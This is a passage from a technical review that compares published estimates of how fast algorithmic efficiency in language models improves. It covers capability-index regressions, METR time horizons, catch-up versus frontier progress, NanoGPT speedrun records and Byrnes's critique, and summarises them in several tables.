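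The main method estimates k from models that share a training recipe, which avoids the collinearity between date and compute. Only three families had enough data: the first Llama models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. The range across families is 1-fold to 50-fold. Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold gain, because its k is only 0.12. The researchers are more suspicious of that result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

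They also tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, which gave an estimate of ninefold a year (3 to 40). This probably overstates progress somewhat, because underestimating a model's compute makes it look more efficient than it is and so more likely to set a record.

### How the slope determines the rate

Other ways of estimating k gave very different rates from the same models. Fitting one line to all the models, with no term for date, gave a k of 0.22, which is probably too high because this method attributes all of the improvement to size. The yearly gain was 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) for the most capable models and 3.5-fold (2.6 to 4.8) for those with the highest b.

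A least-squares regression on both compute and release date gave an estimated efficiency gain of 20-fold a year (7 to 40), though the researchers caution that it cannot cleanly separate their effects. That rate and the regression's yearly rise in b of 0.37 imply a k of about 0.124.

Nearly all the disagreement comes from the value of k. If the best models gain 0.55 units a year and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, algorithms account for the remaining 0.55 − k ln 4.1 units. Dividing that by k gives the growth rate of efficiency.

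| Method | k | Gain implied by this calculation | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line through all models | 0.22 | 3.0-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Slope within Llama families | 0.168 | 6.4-fold | 6-fold |
| Least squares with date | 0.124 | 21-fold | 20-fold |

The match is rough, since each method uses somewhat different models. Still, the match means a better index would not narrow the estimate much unless it also led to a better value of k.

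As a further check, the researchers compared models of similar capability. They divided capability into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and measured how fast the compute needed to reach each band fell. The ten usable bands gave yearly reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. These estimates are erratic when models are released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

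### Task time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use it to estimate algorithmic progress:

growth of efficiency = (growth of horizon)/ε − growth of compute

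All three growth rates are logarithmic. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. It plays the same role as the scaling exponent in the earlier regressions.

The estimates are about 0.45 for ε and 1.265 a year, in natural log units, for the growth of efficiency, or 3.5-fold a year. The 95% interval for efficiency growth is 0.667 to 3.614, or 1.9-fold to 37-fold. METR found that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of 1.19 a year. Dividing by ε (0.454) gives 2.62, and subtracting the 1.265 for efficiency implies that compute grew by about 1.35 a year, or 3.9-fold.

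The estimate is sensitive to how fast time horizons are growing. METR's researchers saw signs that the doubling time had shortened to four months in 2024. With the same elasticity and compute growth, that would imply a 25-fold yearly gain in efficiency instead of 3.5-fold.

The elasticity comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers inferred most of these models' time horizons from benchmark scores. They tested the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for unbalanced training.

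Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, about 15 trillion tokens, far more than the smallest model could use efficiently. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a balanced run could match the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model with about a fifth of its compute, while the 405-billion-parameter model was already close to balanced. Correcting for this imbalance widens the family's range of compute from about 50-fold to 260-fold and lowers the slope by about 30%. The same correction to the capability index would make Llama 3.1's k even smaller and its 20-fold rate even faster, so unbalanced training does not explain why the family is an outlier.

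Whitfill and colleagues point out that their estimate closely matches the earlier figure of about threefold a year for pretraining and has the advantage of including post-training. But a measure that includes both should show faster improvement than pretraining alone. If pretraining efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year, a total of 3.5-fold leaves only 1.25-fold for post-training. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training gains at threefold a year, without giving its reasoning. That would make the total more than eightfold.

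### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. It separates two questions that earlier work often combined.

Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Researchers can observe this directly. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve from better algorithms if compute stayed the same. Measuring it requires a counterfactual, such as how well a 2012 design would have performed with far more compute than anyone used to train it.

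Catch-up can be faster because developers can train a new model to imitate an existing one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, a small model distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of BERT's training compute. This reduction is available only to developers who already have BERT. Epoch AI notes that distillation does not let developers surpass the capabilities of the largest model trained so far. Competitors also learn from existing models that a capability is possible, and sometimes how to achieve it.

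Forecasting when a small group could train today's best model requires the catch-up rate, while forecasting how quickly AI would advance on a fixed stock of chips requires the frontier rate. The capability-index paper's main method is closer to measuring frontier progress, since it leaves out distilled models and follows the most capable ones. The paper's direct matching measures catch-up.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he listed the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had used. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The data run from March 2023 to September 2025 and include 80 models that scored at least 5 and have reasonably reliable compute estimates.

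He prefers this to the main method of the capability-index paper, which estimates k from only 12 models. He also sees no reason to exclude distilled models from a measure of catch-up, because developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can.

### How the same lines give 16-fold and 57-fold

Twelve of the thirteen score levels had enough models to fit a line. The slopes range from 0.32 to 4.48 orders of magnitude per year, or about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher weighted each level by how reliable he judged it to be. He gave zero weight to the four highest levels, which had few models and short histories, and weights from 5 to 9 to the others.

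| Summary of the slopes | Powers of ten per year | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 12 levels | 1.21 | 16-fold |
| Weighted median | 1.22 | 17-fold |
| Unweighted mean | 1.48 | 30-fold |
| Weighted mean | 1.76 | 57-fold |
| Weighted mean without the level at 45 | 1.39 | 25-fold |

Scher published the median and both means, and the other two rows can be calculated from his table. His weighted mean gives the highest levels zero weight, which removes three of the slower slopes and raises the mean from 30-fold to 57-fold. His headline rounds this to 60. The weighted mean is also far above the median because it includes a 30,000-fold estimate for the level at a score of 45. The trend line for that level starts with Grok 3, a model with very high compute that xAI released in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute.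 Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve that much in a week.

The median depends more than the weighted mean on which models the data set includes, although medians usually resist outliers better than means. When Scher included models with less reliable compute estimates, the median rose from 16-fold to 70-fold while the weighted mean barely changed, at 55-fold. With only the most reliable estimates, the median was 13-fold and the weighted mean 47-fold. The median gives full weight to the high levels, where data are sparse, and those levels change most when models are added or removed.

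Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the capability-index paper, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Scher refitted the lines without either model, which lowered the weighted mean to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he considered the drop in the mean significant. He still expects the method to overstate catch-up, because developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. He agrees that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catch-up.

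Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models shows costs shifting from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, which implies that training efficiency rose at least 40-fold a year. But Qwen3-30B-A3B costs more to run on the benchmarks because it writes many more tokens per answer. Scher thinks the higher running cost matters little, since the cost per task is usually small compared with the budget of someone trying to do harm, but Shah thinks it matters for economically useful work.

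Scher's overall judgement is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. DeepSeek reached a score of 65 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and Shah each predicted the least compute needed to reach that score a year later, by 29 September 2026. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. Checking either prediction requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, since Artificial Analysis can change its benchmarks.

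### A fixed loss target after 2023

One recent estimate still uses loss. It is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 nats as quickly as possible. They must all train on the same text with eight Nvidia chips, and the model can have at most about 124 million active parameters. Every record comes with its code and training curves, so researchers don't have to guess how much compute it used.

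*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used the records and OpenAI's original GPT-2 to estimate efficiency gains from 2019 to 2026. With data and model size fixed, developers cut the number of operations needed about 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. Better text and better use of it add roughly another factor of ten, bringing the combined gain to 2.2-fold a year.

The data factor is much less certain because OpenAI did not publish how many passes GPT-2's training made over its text. Gundlach assumed ten. He thinks the compute estimate could be three times too high or too low, which would put the yearly rate between 1.9-fold and 2.6-fold. Some winning tricks probably work only for small models on this one target, which would make the estimate too high. But the fixed model size and text rule out several kinds of improvement that the broader estimates include.

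### The estimates together

All figures in the table are yearly factors by which the compute needed for a given performance fell.

| Estimate | Data | Outcome | Treatment of compute | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Perplexity | Fitted exponents on parameters and data | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 (95% in Epoch AI's review, 90% in the paper's abstract) |
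| *Rosetta Stone*, main method | Models to 2025 | Index of 38 benchmarks | Slope within Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, highest b at each date | Models to 2025 | Same index | Slope within Llama families | 9 | 3 to 40 (across families) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, one line | Models to 2025 | Same index | Slope across all models, no date term | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 (95%) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, least squares | Models to 2025 | Same index | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
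| *Rosetta Stone*, matching | Models to 2025 | Same index | Compute compared at similar capability | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 (range of bands) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's models, 2019–2025 | 50% time horizon | Slope within Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 (95%) |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 80 models, 2023–2025 | Index of 10 benchmarks | Lowest compute to reach each score | 57 | None given |
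| MIRI, median | 80 models, 2023–2025 | Same index of 10 | Lowest compute to reach each score | 16 | None given |
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | Speedrun records and GPT-2, 2019–2026 | Loss | Estimated operations | 1.6 | None given |
| Gundlach, with data gains | Speedrun records and GPT-2, 2019–2026 | Loss and a benchmark | Estimated operations | 2.2 | None given |

The one-line and least-squares estimates use the same index and largely the same models, but their intervals do not overlap because each interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. The estimates are also not fully independent. The capability-index, time-horizon and catch-up estimates all use Epoch AI's compute data, and the main index method and the time-horizon method both depend on Llama 3.1.

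Ho reviewed most of these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. He thinks that even the estimates that use benchmark scores only partly capture post-training, because too little data on post-training compute is public. His own guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all training compute is counted, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He says this guess could easily change from day to day.

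### Similar figures for different quantities

Several well-known figures are much closer together than those in the table. Byrnes (2026) compares three of them in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and argues that their agreement is a coincidence.

| Source | Published figure | Compute counted | Performance held fixed | Byrnes's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Halving every 8 months | Training | Perplexity | Mostly a few changes whose value grows with scale |
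| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | About fourfold a year, or 6 months | Training cost | Coding and other tasks | Partly double counting with hardware |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | About threefold a year, or 7.6 months | Running the model | Benchmark scores | Distillation from ever-better large models |

The third figure is about using models, not training them. A developer can distil a stronger large model into a smaller one that matches the quality of last year's models. Each answer then takes less compute, even if nobody has found a more efficient way to train the large model.

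Byrnes illustrates double counting with a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, so utilisation falls to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outside observer sees more compute at the same utilisation. Multiplying the company's gain by the growth in its chips would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes infers this double counting from Amodei's wording and admits that he has no experience of training language models.

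Byrnes's explanation of the eight-month figure relies on the finding that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale. He argues that the regression would report progress even if developers had done nothing after 2018 except train larger transformers. One commenter objected that the data include many models from after 2018 with different dates and sizes, so if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should find no progress among them. The objection holds only when the fitted exponent matches the transformer's own. Byrnes's explanation is therefore possible, but the regression does not automatically produce the error he describes.

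Byrnes estimates the total gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the rebalancing of parameters and data. He first estimated three- to fivefold, then raised the figure after readers listed methods from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the retraining experiments did not test. One of these methods, the Muon optimiser, may provide about a twofold gain by itself.

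Byrnes also checked his account against nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73 to match GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed about 6-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, better use of the hardware 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold, figures he chose to fit the total. If so, the three factors other than cheaper hardware together cut the cost 1.9-fold a year, and learning algorithms alone cut it about 1.3-fold a year.
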